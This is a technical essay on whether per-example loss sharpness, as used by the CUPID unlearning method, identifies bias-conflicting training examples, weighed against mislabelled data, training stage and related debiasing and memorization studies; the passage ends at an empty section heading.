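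$$\text{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x L_t(x + h v_i) - \nabla_x L_t(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss in epoch $t$, $T$ the number of epochs and $n = 10$ the number of nudges. Up to a constant, this estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian. Squaring stops positive and negative curvature from cancelling. Garg and colleagues average over epochs because input curvature rises and then falls during training.

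They compared their scores with those of Feldman and Zhang and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, rising to 0.90 and 0.87 on the examples with the highest memorization scores. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because cosine similarity is not a correlation. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The most memorized examples also probably have similar memorization scores, which raises their cosine similarity further.

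A better test is to plant wrong labels and see whether the score finds them. The measure here is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Garg and colleagues compared curvature with the network's lack of confidence and with Confident Learning, an established method that looks for label errors by cross-validation:

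| Data | Wrong labels | Input curvature | Lack of confidence | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 84.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 81.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 84.6% |

Mislabelled examples have high input curvature. Curvature also identifies them better than low confidence does. This suggests that curvature carries some information beyond the network's error, although part of the gain may come from averaging over epochs.

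Even when the AUROC is high, most of the top-ranked pictures can be correctly labelled. At 1% noise, 500 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 pictures have wrong labels. If the scores of correctly and wrongly labelled pictures followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 90.9% only about 145 of the 500 highest-scoring pictures would have wrong labels.

In networks trained without weight decay, pictures that appear twice in the data under different labels had 36 of the 60 highest scores on CIFAR-100 and 45 of the 100 highest on ImageNet. One ImageNet picture of a bottle and a corkscrew is labelled "red wine" in one copy and "corkscrew" in the other. If the copies are identical, no network can fit both labels, and the best it can do is give each a probability of 50%, where curvature tends to be highest.

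The leave-out scores missed these duplicates. Garg and colleagues suspect that Feldman and Zhang's networks had not trained long enough to memorize them, and that the random subsets make the scores unreliable for duplicates. The subsets alone would lower the scores considerably. A network trained on the first copy was also trained on the second 70% of the time, so it predicts the first copy's label about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 65% of the time. A network not trained on the first copy predicts that label at most 30% of the time. The memorization score therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.65, well below that of an ordinary wrong label.

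### What carries over to the weights

CUPID takes its steps in the weights, so these percentages don't carry over to it, and even the order of the examples may differ. On a dataset of clothing pictures, Garg and colleagues found that dark, low-contrast clothes tended to have high input curvature, but in the linear model from earlier, dark pictures have lower sharpness in the weights.

The same linear model shows which results might carry over. With two labels, input curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label, and one-step sharpness is proportional to $1-p$. Both are high when the network is unsure about a picture, so ambiguous pictures and conflicting duplicates should be sharp by either measure. Before the network fits a mislabelled picture, it confidently gives the recorded label a very low probability, so one-step sharpness is high but curvature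 is low. The curvature is high only while the network is changing its answer, and an average over all epochs includes that period. Wrong labels should therefore be at least as easy to find by one-step sharpness as by input curvature, if one measures the sharpness before the network fits them.

There is less direct evidence than one might think that individual examples are sharp in the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, study curvature in the weights and write that memorized examples are often sharp individually. But two of the four works they cite for this, including the one by Garg and colleagues, measured curvature in the input. They think the distinction doesn't matter for this point. That is reasonable for the general claim that memorized examples are fragile, but the distinction may matter when splitting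 examples at a percentile, because the split depends on their exact ranking.

Garg and colleagues' ranking gives some support to the idea behind CUPID, that shortcut examples are flat. For the class "tench", a freshwater fish, the ImageNet pictures with the lowest curvature showed people holding the fish. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to associate the label with the people. This evidence comes from only one class, and they judged it by eye.

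A recent result on image generators is less encouraging for rankings of single examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (October 2026) studied diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise. They trained models on between 128 and 10,240 pictures and counted how often the output reproduced a training picture. The average input curvature of the training pictures rose as copying increased. In the models trained on faces, this average began to differ from the average for held-out pictures at about the time that copying sped up. But the curvature of a single training picture did not predict how often the model copied it.

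Sule and colleagues then used a leave-out definition of memorization and proved an upper bound on it. The bound's main term is the picture's curvature, measured in a model trained without it, times the squared distance to the nearest other training picture. Two pictures with equal curvature can therefore have very different bounds if one is more isolated. Because this is an upper bound, high curvature allows memorization but doesn't guarantee it. They call the result a "plausibility argument" because it depends on a long list of assumptions. Diffusion models of this kind also have no labels to get wrong, so the comparison with classifiers is loose. Still, a measure that is reliable when averaged over many examples can be unreliable for ranking them.

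### Fifty exceptions and two hundred wrong labels

Suppose that 10,000 training pictures are labelled "waterbird". Of these, 9,750 show waterbirds on water, 50 show waterbirds on land and are therefore bias-conflicting, and 200 are mislabelled pictures of landbirds on land. A 5% cut selects 500 pictures, so at most 10% of them can be bias-conflicting, as the precision formula for CUPID implies. If the partition finds every sharp picture, the causal set contains the 50 bias-conflicting pictures, the 200 mislabelled ones and 250 of waterbirds on water.

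The earlier model with one weight for the bird and one for the background shows what happens next. Let the bird weight be 1, the background weight 2 and the strength of the background signal 2, so the bird contributes 1 to the margin and the background 4. For a mislabelled landbird on land, both features count against the recorded label:

| Picture, all with the label "waterbird" | Number | Margin | Error $1-p$ |
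|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 9,750 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.007 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0.953 |
| Landbird on land (mislabelled) | 200 | −1 − 4 = −5 | 0.993 |

The margin's gradient has the same length for all three kinds of picture, so the error determines their order of sharpness, and the mislabelled pictures are the sharpest. Selecting fewer pictures would not help, because the sharpest 50 or even 200 would all be mislabelled.

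CUPID uses the average gradient of the causal set as the direction for forgetting causal features. If no labels were wrong, the causal set would consist of the 50 exceptions and 450 ordinary pictures, and its average gradient would be about −0.10 for the bird weight and +0.18 for the background weight. Following it would lower the bird weight, as intended. With the 200 wrong labels in the set, the average gradient is about +0.30 for the bird weight and +0.98 for the background weight. Following it makes the network *better* at telling waterbirds from landbirds, because this is the fastest way to raise the loss on landbirds labelled "waterbird".

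CUPID projects the gradient of the whole forget set onto this direction rather than following the direction itself, but that doesn't fix the problem here. The 200 wrong labels have a larger total error than all the other pictures together, so the gradient of the whole forget set is also positive for both weights. The model is an extreme case because it can't fit the wrong labels at all. A real network that had fitted them would have much smaller gradients on them. Kwon and colleagues report no test of CUPID with planted wrong labels, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

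The harm wrong labels do also depends on whether their gradients agree. Merullo and colleagues argue that each memorized example is sharp in its own direction. Averaging over many examples leaves each of these directions with only a tiny share of the curvature, so memorization looks flat across a dataset, while directions that many examples share remain sharp.

Merullo and colleagues tested this on an image network trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures. The network gave the planted wrong label for 81.6% of those pictures and classified 10.5% correctly. After they removed the parts of two layers' weights with the lowest average curvature, it gave the planted label for 3.5% and classified 66.5% correctly. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The wrong labels seem to have been stored mostly in directions in which the loss is flat on average.

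Something similar could protect CUPID's average gradient. If 200 mislabelled examples have gradients of length 1, all at right angles to each other, the sum has a length of only about 14. Fifty exceptions whose gradients have length 1 and point the same way have a sum of length 50, so they would dominate. In the bird example, the mislabelled pictures' gradients all point the same way, and their sum has a length of 200. Random errors among many classes should be closer to the right-angle case, because the mislabelled pictures show many different things. Systematic errors, such as annotators repeatedly confusing the same two species, should be closer to the bird example, and sharpness alone can't distinguish them from random errors.

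### Possible remedies

Once the causal set contains every exception and every wrong label, widening the cut adds only ordinary pictures. In the bird example, the errors on these pictures are so small that including all 9,750 would still leave the bird weight with the wrong sign. Kwon and colleagues attribute a stabilizing effect to such pictures, which could counteract a few outliers, but not when wrong labels outnumber the exceptions by four to one.

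Training several networks and keeping only the examples that are sharp in all of them would remove examples that were sharp by chance, such as pictures that one network happened to learn late, but would probably keep the mislabelled ones. The same wrong labels are present in every run, and Feldman and Zhang found that memorization scores on CIFAR-100 were highly consistent between independent sets of networks and similar across different architectures.

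It would be more useful to check whether an example helps the network with *other* examples. A picture of a waterbird on land should help it recognize other waterbirds on land, while a randomly mislabelled picture shouldn't help with any others. Feldman and Zhang's method can measure this, but it requires training thousands of networks. It would also miss an exception that no other picture resembles.

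The obvious way to filter out wrong labels separately is to remove the examples that are hardest to learn, but bias-conflicting examples are hard to learn too. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) ran several such filters on biased data with wrong labels. The filters removed almost all of about 5,000 wrong labels, but also removed bias-conflicting examples. The bias-conflicting examples survived when Ahn and Yun gave them 50 times the normal weight in training, which requires already knowing which examples they are.

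Skipping the filter is no better. On coloured digits with 1% bias-conflicting examples and 10% wrong labels, ordinary training reached 39.2% accuracy on balanced test data, Learning from Failure 29.9% and Just Train Twice 63.2%. Ahn and Yun found that the scores these methods use overlap between correctly labelled bias-conflicting examples and mislabelled bias-aligned ones. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tested debiasing methods on mislabelled coloured digits and concluded that how much the wrong labels hurt depends on the method's strategy.

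Ahn and Yun's own method, DENEB, uses a score that ignores the label. It first trains a biased network, mostly on pictures with a low loss, which tend to be bias-aligned and correctly labelled. It then computes the entropy of that network's prediction for each picture,

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is low when the network is sure of its answer, whether or not the answer matches the label. A mislabelled landbird on land still looks like a landbird on land, so its entropy is low. A waterbird on land gives the network conflicting evidence, so its entropy is higher. In the bird example, the entropy is 0.04 for both ordinary and mislabelled pictures and 0.19 for the exceptions. DENEB samples pictures in proportion to their entropy and trains the final network with a method that tolerates wrong labels.

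DENEB reached 91.8% on the coloured digits. On photographs of actions with 10% wrong labels, it reached 62.3%, against 54.4% for ordinary training. But entropy doesn't always solve the problem. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the shortcut is a type of image corruption, with 1% bias-conflicting examples and 10% wrong labels, DENEB reached only 26.1%, against 25.4% for ordinary training.

Curvature in the weights might work similarly to entropy. In the bird example, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about seven times as large for the exceptions as for the other two kinds of example. Confident mistakes therefore have low curvature, which is an advantage when many of them are mislabelled.

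Either score would be easy to try in CUPID, because computing it requires only the original network and the forget set. DENEB, however, trains its biased network on the whole training set specifically for this purpose. An ordinary network that has fitted the exceptions confidently would have low entropy and low curvature on them too.

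## When in training the signal is measured

One-step sharpness is roughly $\eta\,(1-p)\,G$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $G$ is how far a step of unit length can move the margin. The error $1-p$ shrinks as the network fits an example, so a picture can be among the sharpest in its class in one epoch and among the flat ones a few epochs later.

Take a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land, both with $G = 10$, and CUPID's step of $\eta = 0.001$:

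| Stage | $p$, on water | $p$, on land | Sharpness, on water | Sharpness, on land | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 16 |
| Late | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 10 |

A sharpness partition uses only the order of the examples, which depends on the ratio of their values, so the tiny values in the second row are not a problem in themselves. Late in training, the picture on water would be the sharper one if its $G$ were more than ten times the other picture's, and photographs may well differ by that much.

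Longer training can widen the gap or close it. For examples that the network has fitted, $1-p$ is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, so the ratio depends on the difference between the margins. The margins in the second row are 6.9 and 4.6. If training doubles both, the ratio grows from 10 to about 100. If the bias-conflicting picture's margin comes within 0.7 of the other, the ratio falls to 2, and ordinary differences in $G$ can reverse the order. Many examples would also tie at $p = 0.99999$, because the rise in the loss there is about 0.0000001, close to the smallest change that standard single-precision arithmetic can register.

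On Waterbirds, the gap between a model's outputs for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land seems to close quickly. *Say My Name* (2024), which proposes a method for discovering a model's biases, plots these outputs for a ResNet-50. At epoch 6 the two groups were clearly separate, and many of the waterbirds on land formed a peak below the level of a random guess. By epoch 10 that peak had disappeared.

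There is also reason to expect some difference to remain at the end of training, because the gradients of the two groups must cancel at a minimum of the average loss, as in the toy case behind PGD. The larger group therefore has the smaller average gradient. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) confirms this pattern on photographs of faces. At the end of training, men had a larger gradient norm than women, but the order reversed once enough additional copies of the men were added to the training data. However, this applies to a group's average gradient, and individual bias-aligned examples can still have large gradients.

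The number of epochs is a poor measure of how far a network's training has progressed, because progress also depends on the learning rate and the architecture. In an experiment in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026), a tenfold increase in the learning rate lowered the training loss at the final epoch from about 0.208 to 0.003. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) found that a rare subgroup making up 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures needed 157% extra training to reach a threshold of 90% with a ResNet-50, and 280% with a VGG19.

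### Self-influence, measured early

Jung and colleagues provide the best evidence for measuring early. Their score, self-influence, estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if that example were left out of training:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{self}}(x) \approx g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss over the whole training set. Self-influence uses the inverse of $H$, so it is very different from curvature along the gradient. Suppose a network has two weights, and the average loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Example A has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and example B has $(0, 1)$. The curvature along the gradient is 100 for A and 1 for B, but the self-influence is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. One-step sharpness would be about the same for both, because their gradients are equally long. A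 high self-influence means that the example pushes the weights in directions that barely affect the loss on the rest of the data.

Results on self-influence therefore don't automatically transfer to CUPID's measure. But the two scores share a weakness, because each contains the network's error on the example, and self-influence squares it.

The precision of self-influence is mostly below 25% on ordinary trained networks. Jung and colleagues found that it declined substantially during training on corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% to 5% bias-conflicting examples.

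They explain this by how bias-conflicting examples differ from mislabelled ones, to which researchers more often apply self-influence. A landbird labelled "waterbird" contradicts what the network has learned about birds. A gull in a desert still looks like other gulls, so a network that has learned something about them can fit it without much special treatment. The gull stands out only while the network relies almost entirely on the background.

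Jung and colleagues therefore train a separate network for only five epochs. They use generalized cross-entropy, the modified loss that also entrenches the shortcut in Learning from Failure, and compute the score from the last layer alone. They call the result bias-conditioned self-influence. The table compares it with ordinary self-influence. In each case they selected as many examples as there were bias-conflicting ones:

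| Data | Bias-conflicting share | Precision, self-influence | Precision, bias-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 31.94% | 92.08% |
| Coloured digits | 2% | 39.35% | 82.86% |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 37.91% | 44.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.33% | 38.33% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.19% | 50.45% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.17% | 60.48% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20% | 41.11% | 69.48% |
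| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 50% | 58.73% | 71.78% |
| NICO (animals in contexts) | varies | 89.37% | 90.86% |

The biased loss helped in eight of the nine cases, sometimes by a very large margin, and hurt in one. But Jung and colleagues computed both scores after five epochs, so the table shows the effect of the loss function, not the timing. The evidence on timing is the decline they observed during training. Eight of the nine values for ordinary self-influence are above 25%, which is consistent with that decline, though most of the datasets differ from those on which they found precision below 25%.

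The precision reported for Waterbirds is that of the full method, which takes the 100 highest-scoring pictures of each class from each of three separately trained networks and keeps those that all three selected. Of the pictures it kept, 64.26% were bias-conflicting. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 0.5% share of bias-conflicting pictures, one network selected 1,000 pictures with a precision of 13.27%, while the intersection of three had about 202 pictures and a precision of 45.57%. Intersecting the selections therefore raised the precision but reduced the number of bias-conflicting pictures found by almost a third, from about 133 to 92.

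They then fine-tuned a biased network on the selected pictures, together with a smaller contribution from the rest of the data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.74% to 87.64%. When they started from a network that another method had already partly debiased, it reached 89.67% if they selected the pictures with the biased loss and 88.73% if they used ordinary cross-entropy, so the biased loss was not essential on this dataset. The final accuracy also hardly changed when they trained the selecting network for between 3 and 11 epochs, although one epoch was too few.

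The formula for self-influence approximates the effect of leaving an example out only if the average gradient is close to zero, and after five epochs it usually isn't. A score measured that early may still sort the examples well, but it can't be read as an estimate of that effect.

Measuring the signal early also works only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the causal feature. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) trained networks for 500 epochs on data in which group membership, such as whether a picture was inverted, correlated with the label. When the group was easier to recognize than the class, networks amplified the bias most strongly at the start. When the class was easier, they dampened the bias at the start and began to use group membership later. In that case, a bias-conflicting example wouldn't stand out at epoch 5.

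### Blurring the pictures after training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, recommends measuring the signal at the end of training, once the network has converged. The method blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, the blur covers about a tenth of the image's width, which destroys fine detail but preserves coarse shapes and colours. The method doesn't require choosing a threshold or finding an early epoch.

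The label changed about ten times as often for bias-conflicting pictures as for bias-aligned ones. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages:

| Group | Pictures | Label changed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 256 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 130 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 39 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 37 |

The blur flagged 462 pictures, 169 of them bias-conflicting, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Just Train Twice, which collects early mistakes, flagged about 257 pictures, with a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46%. Neither set is clearly better, and they come from differently trained networks.

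Kumar then split each label into flagged and unflagged examples and retrained the network with the four resulting pseudo-groups contributing equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups contributed equally. This works despite the modest precision because only 76 waterbirds are flagged, 39 of them on land, and these 76 now make up a quarter of the training samples. The share of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to about 13%. The share of landbirds on water rises less, from 3.8% to about 9%, because most flagged landbirds are on land. Test accuracy also rose less for landbirds on water, from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with a 23.5-point rise for waterbirds on land.

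Some of that improvement may come from class balance rather than the blur. Equal pseudo-groups also raise the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%, which alone should help with waterbirds on land. Kumar doesn't report results for a network trained with balanced classes and no flags. The work is a single-author preprint with one dataset, one random seed and one blur size, and Kumar presents it as a report of an observation rather than a complete study.

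Kumar also says that the loss no longer distinguishes the two kinds of example after convergence, but gives no figures for this. Even when losses are close to zero, their ranking can still be informative. Counting the bias-conflicting pictures among the 462 with the highest loss in the same network would be an easy check.

### What a changed label means

Kumar interprets the changes as a sign of memorization. On this account, the network classifies bias-aligned images by a shared rule but memorizes the others one by one, so its predictions for those images are fragile.

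Blur affects some features more than others, though. It removes the texture of the feathers and the shape of the beak but leaves a blue background blue. Suppose the bird contributes 5 to the margin and the background 3. The margin is 8 for a waterbird on water and 2 for a waterbird on land, so the network gets both right. If the blur halves the bird's contribution, the margins become 5.5 and −0.5, and only the second label changes. It changes because the network was using the bird, and no memorization is involved.

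Kumar's accuracies suggest that this accounts for many of the changes. The network correctly classified 77.8% of new landbirds on water. Even if it had fitted every training picture, only about 22% of the training landbirds on water would be memorized by the leave-out definition, meaning that the network would classify them correctly only if it had trained on them. But the blur changed the label of 70.7%, so most of these changes must involve pictures that the network would probably have classified correctly without training on them. For waterbirds on land, at most 43% would be memorized, and the blur changed the label of 69.6%.

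One could check this by blurring bias-conflicting test pictures that the network classifies correctly. It can't have memorized those, so if its predictions for them change just as often, memorization isn't the explanation. Blurring only the bird or only the background would be a more direct test, and it's easy to do because the Waterbirds pictures are composites.

Preliminary evidence from Kumar suggests that the separation gets worse at earlier checkpoints, the reverse of what Jung and colleagues found for self-influence. Both accounts of the blur predict this. Early in training, the bird might contribute 1 to the margin and the background 4, so a waterbird on land has a margin of −3. If the blur halves the bird's contribution, the margin falls to −3.5, and the network gives the same wrong label as before.

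### Do the two findings conflict?

Jung and colleagues measure the effect of changing the weights and Kumar measures the effect of changing the pixels, so both findings can be true of the same network. But the size of the change may matter more than whether it is made to the weights or the pixels. Self-influence and one-step sharpness describe the loss very close to the current weights, where it barely changes for an image that the network classifies with near certainty. A heavy blur is a large change, and it can switch the predicted class even when the network was confident.

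If the size of the disturbance is what matters, a large disturbance of the *weights* should also separate the groups late in training, and two experiments suggest that it does. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) removed neurons one at a time from a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA until its prediction for a chosen picture changed, while trying to preserve its predictions for other pictures. They did this for 100 pictures of blond men, the rare group, and 100 pictures from other groups. The predictions for the blond men generally changed after far fewer removals. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons tied to one of these men also improved the network's worst-group accuracy on new pictures, which suggests that those neurons stored something specific to the training pictures.

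In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) set up to three neurons to zero in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing the neurons with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points for the bias-conflicting groups but by at most 2.15 points for the bias-aligned groups.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because this network had not fitted its training data. It was right on over 97% of the bias-aligned training pictures, but on only 47.83% of landbirds on water and 69.64% of waterbirds on land. A group that the network gets half right probably has many pictures near the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance will move some of them across. Trained networks can also differ greatly in how well they fit the training data, even when the data and architecture are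 the same. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained got every training picture right.

In a linear approximation, the shortest step in the weights that changes a prediction has length $m/G$, which is 0.69 and 0.46 for the two late pictures in the first table. Unlike one-step sharpness, these distances don't shrink towards zero as the network becomes more certain. But they differ by a factor of only 1.5, so fairly small differences in $G$ are enough to reverse their order. If a test with large steps still separates the groups in a network that has fitted both, this is probably because $G$ is larger for bias-conflicting examples. The test would then give information beyond the loss, which the sharpness proposal needs.

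CUPID's step is much smaller than these distances. With $G = 10$, a step of 0.001 moves the margin by 0.01. Increasing $\eta$ by a factor of several hundred would turn the measure into a test of the other kind without extra computation, but Kwon and colleagues report results for only one step size.

### The checkpoint that CUPID uses

Kwon and colleagues measure sharpness on the original network, after 10 epochs of training and before any unlearning. It is hard to tell whether that is early or late in training. With their batches of 128, 10 epochs on the usual 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures come to about 380 updates. Jung and colleagues aim for 500 to 2,000 updates when they want an early-stage network. The comparison is rough, because the speed of learning also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and whether the network starts from pretrained weights, which Kwon and colleagues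 don't specify.

They also give no training accuracy for the bias-conflicting examples at that point, but they observe that accuracy on these examples rose during unlearning, so the original network can't have fitted all of them. On the Waterbirds training set, NegGrad ended with an accuracy of about 7% on the bias-conflicting group. If this accuracy was higher than at the start, the original network misclassified nearly all of these pictures. Sharpness would then separate the groups well, as it does in the histogram, but the network's mistakes would separate them about as well and take less computation.

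Biased NICO++ may have the opposite problem, because the network may also misclassify pictures in the majority. Kwon and colleagues retrained a network without the forgotten class, and it correctly classified 94.68% of the retained training pictures. If only 0.5% of the retained pictures were bias-conflicting, at least 4.8% were bias-aligned pictures that the network got wrong. The original network may have had a similar error rate on the forgotten class. If so, misclassified bias-aligned pictures alone could almost fill a causal set of 5%.

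The stage of training affects CUPID's update as well as its partition. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) argues that the influence of one example on another changes as a network goes through distinct stages of learning. Such changes occurred in a toy model and in language models, and the theory predicts sharp peaks in influence and even changes of sign. The sign of $g_f \cdot g_{\text{causal}}$, a simple measure of this influence, determines whether CUPID erases or strengthens the causal pathway.

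The model of a class with 995 waterbirds on water and 5 on land shows how the sign could change. Assume that the background signal is twice as strong as the bird's and that the partition is perfect, so the causal set contains only the 5 land pictures. The product then has the same sign as $5C - 3A$, where $A$ and $C$ are again the summed errors on the water and land pictures. If the error is 0.02 on each water picture and 0.9 on each land picture, this expression equals $22.5 - 59.7 = -37.2$, and CUPID strengthens the shortcut it should erase. If further training lowers the error on each water picture to 0.002 and the land error stays the same, it equals $22.5 - 6.0 = 16.5$, and the same update erases the shortcut.

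Measuring sharpness earlier in training isn't a simple fix for an unlearning method. Jung and colleagues train new networks on all the data, which CUPID is meant to avoid. Whoever trains the original network could make this unnecessary by saving a copy of the weights after the first few epochs. Measuring the forget set's sharpness at those weights would then take no more computation than measuring it at the final ones.

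## Does a sharp example show that the model uses causal features?

An earlier checkpoint might help sharpness find bias-conflicting examples, but it wouldn't show that the network recognizes those examples by the bird. CUPID's name for its sharpest examples, the "causal-approximated" set, blurs this difference. So does the common phrase that an example "relies on" a feature, which can mean three things:

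1. The example is bias-conflicting. This is a fact about the picture and its label, and anyone could check it without training a network.
2. The trained network classifies the example by its causal features. This is a fact about the network, and it can differ between two networks with the same training data.
3. The example taught the network the causal feature, or the shortcut. This is a fact about training, and checking it requires another network that trained without the example.

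Sharpness is at best evidence that an example is bias-conflicting. It depends on the network's error, so the loss around a photo of a waterbird on land is usually sharpest while the network still labels the bird a landbird. The loss is sharp then because the network relies on the background instead of the bird.

A correct answer on a bias-conflicting training picture doesn't show that the network uses causal features either, because the network may have memorized the picture. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had probably memorized about 40% of the training pictures in its worst group. Such a network might recognize one waterbird on land by an odd branch in a corner of the picture rather than by the bird.

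### Four waterbirds

We can compare four pictures of a waterbird, one for each combination of bird (in clear view or half hidden by branches) and background (water or land). As in earlier examples, the margin is the bird's contribution plus the background's. We assume that $G$, the margin's sensitivity to the weights, is the same for all four, so the error determines their order of sharpness.

In network A, a clear bird contributes 2, a hidden bird contributes 0.5, and the background contributes 3 for or against the correct label. Network B relies more on birds, and the same contributions are 5, 0.5 and 1.

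| Picture | Margin, A | Error, A | Margin, B | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird on water | 5 | 0.007 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Hidden bird on water | 3.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Clear bird on land | −1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Hidden bird on land | −2.5 | 0.92 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

The picture of a clear bird on water is the flattest in both networks, so partitioning by sharpness would label it a shortcut example. But both networks would still classify it correctly if the background contributed nothing, and in network B it is flat mostly because the bird is easy to recognize. Sharpness can't show which feature was needed, because the error depends only on the sum of the bird's and the background's contributions.

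**Hidden bird on water.** Network A gets 3 of its margin of 3.5 from the water, so the label "shortcut" is correct. Network B also gets most of its margin from the water, but for this network the picture is ten times as sharp as the clear bird on land. Labeling network B's two sharpest pictures as causal would select the two hidden birds, which give the network the least evidence. Sharpness alone couldn't distinguish the hidden bird on water from a picture with a wrong label.

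The picture of a clear bird on land is sharp and misclassified in network A. In network B it is flat because the bird outweighs the background, so the clearest case of a network using the causal feature falls on the "shortcut" side. But flatness doesn't prove that the network uses the bird. If network A trained longer and memorized a detail that added 5 to the margin, its margin would be 4, the same as in network B.

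**Hidden bird on land.** Both networks get this picture wrong, so it is sharp in both. It is bias-conflicting, but neither network uses causal features to classify it. If a network gets it right after further training, it has most likely memorized the picture, because the background suggests the wrong class and little of the bird is visible. It is unclear whether the picture shows enough of the bird for any network to learn from.

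In a real network, differences in $G$ could change this order, but they would help only if $G$ happened to be larger for pictures that the network recognizes by the bird.

### The examples that teach a shortcut

The image of the hidden bird on water may matter more than its rank suggests. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that networks learn a shortcut mainly from a few of the examples that contain it, the ones whose causal features are hard to recognize.

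They first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs and scored each picture's difficulty by the length of $p - y$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. This length is the error factor in one-step sharpness, so their score is close to an early measurement of sharpness without $G$.

They then drew a vertical line through 100 pictures of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. At test time they drew the same line on every picture of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. When the 100 training pictures were the easiest in their class, the count was close to zero, but when they were the hardest, the network misclassified almost all the test pictures. Between these extremes, reliance on the line grew faster than linearly with the difficulty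 of the training pictures.

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. After removing all pairs with negation words, they added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. The table gives the accuracy on pairs from the other two classes with "never" added:

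| Training pairs with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

The paper concludes that examples with easy causal features don't contribute to the shortcut. This is too strong for text, where the 100 easiest pairs still account for a 12-point drop, but the difference between the two sets is very large.

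The error factor may explain why. Suppose a network already recognizes birds but has not yet learned the background. If a clear bird contributes 5 to the margin, the error is 0.007. If a hidden bird contributes 0.5, the error is 0.38. Each example changes the background weight in proportion to its error, so one picture of a hidden bird changes it about as much as 56 pictures of clear ones. Early in training, the clear pictures also have large errors. This fits the observation that when the line was on the easiest pictures, the network learned it in the first few epochs and later stopped relying on it.

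In a third experiment, a model was trained to tell men from women in CelebA, using training data in which only men wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not improve it. This is strong evidence about what the examples taught, because the two conditions differ in which pictures were removed, and removing fewer had a larger effect.

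A sharpness partition doesn't isolate the influential pictures. If the shortcut is strong, they become fairly flat once the network has learned it, and the partition groups them with thousands of harmless pictures. When Mulchandani and Kim added a strong line to randomly chosen pictures, almost all of them landed in the easier half of the ranking. Pictures with a weak line were spread evenly across the ranking, so the hardest of them would be among the sharpest in the class, and a partition would classify them as causal.

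One remedy for weak shortcuts is to delete the hardest examples of each class, without knowing which ones carry the shortcut. The network then relies on the shortcut less. This conflicts with partitioning by early sharpness, which would put mostly the same examples in the causal set.

CUPID may select some of these examples even when the shortcut is strong. When bias-conflicting examples are very rare, most of its causal set has to be bias-aligned. Those bias-aligned examples are most likely to be hidden birds on water, because their error is larger than that of clear birds (0.03 versus 0.007 in network A). The "causal" gradient would then come partly from the pictures that contributed most to the network learning the shortcut.

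### Separate scores for the bird and the background

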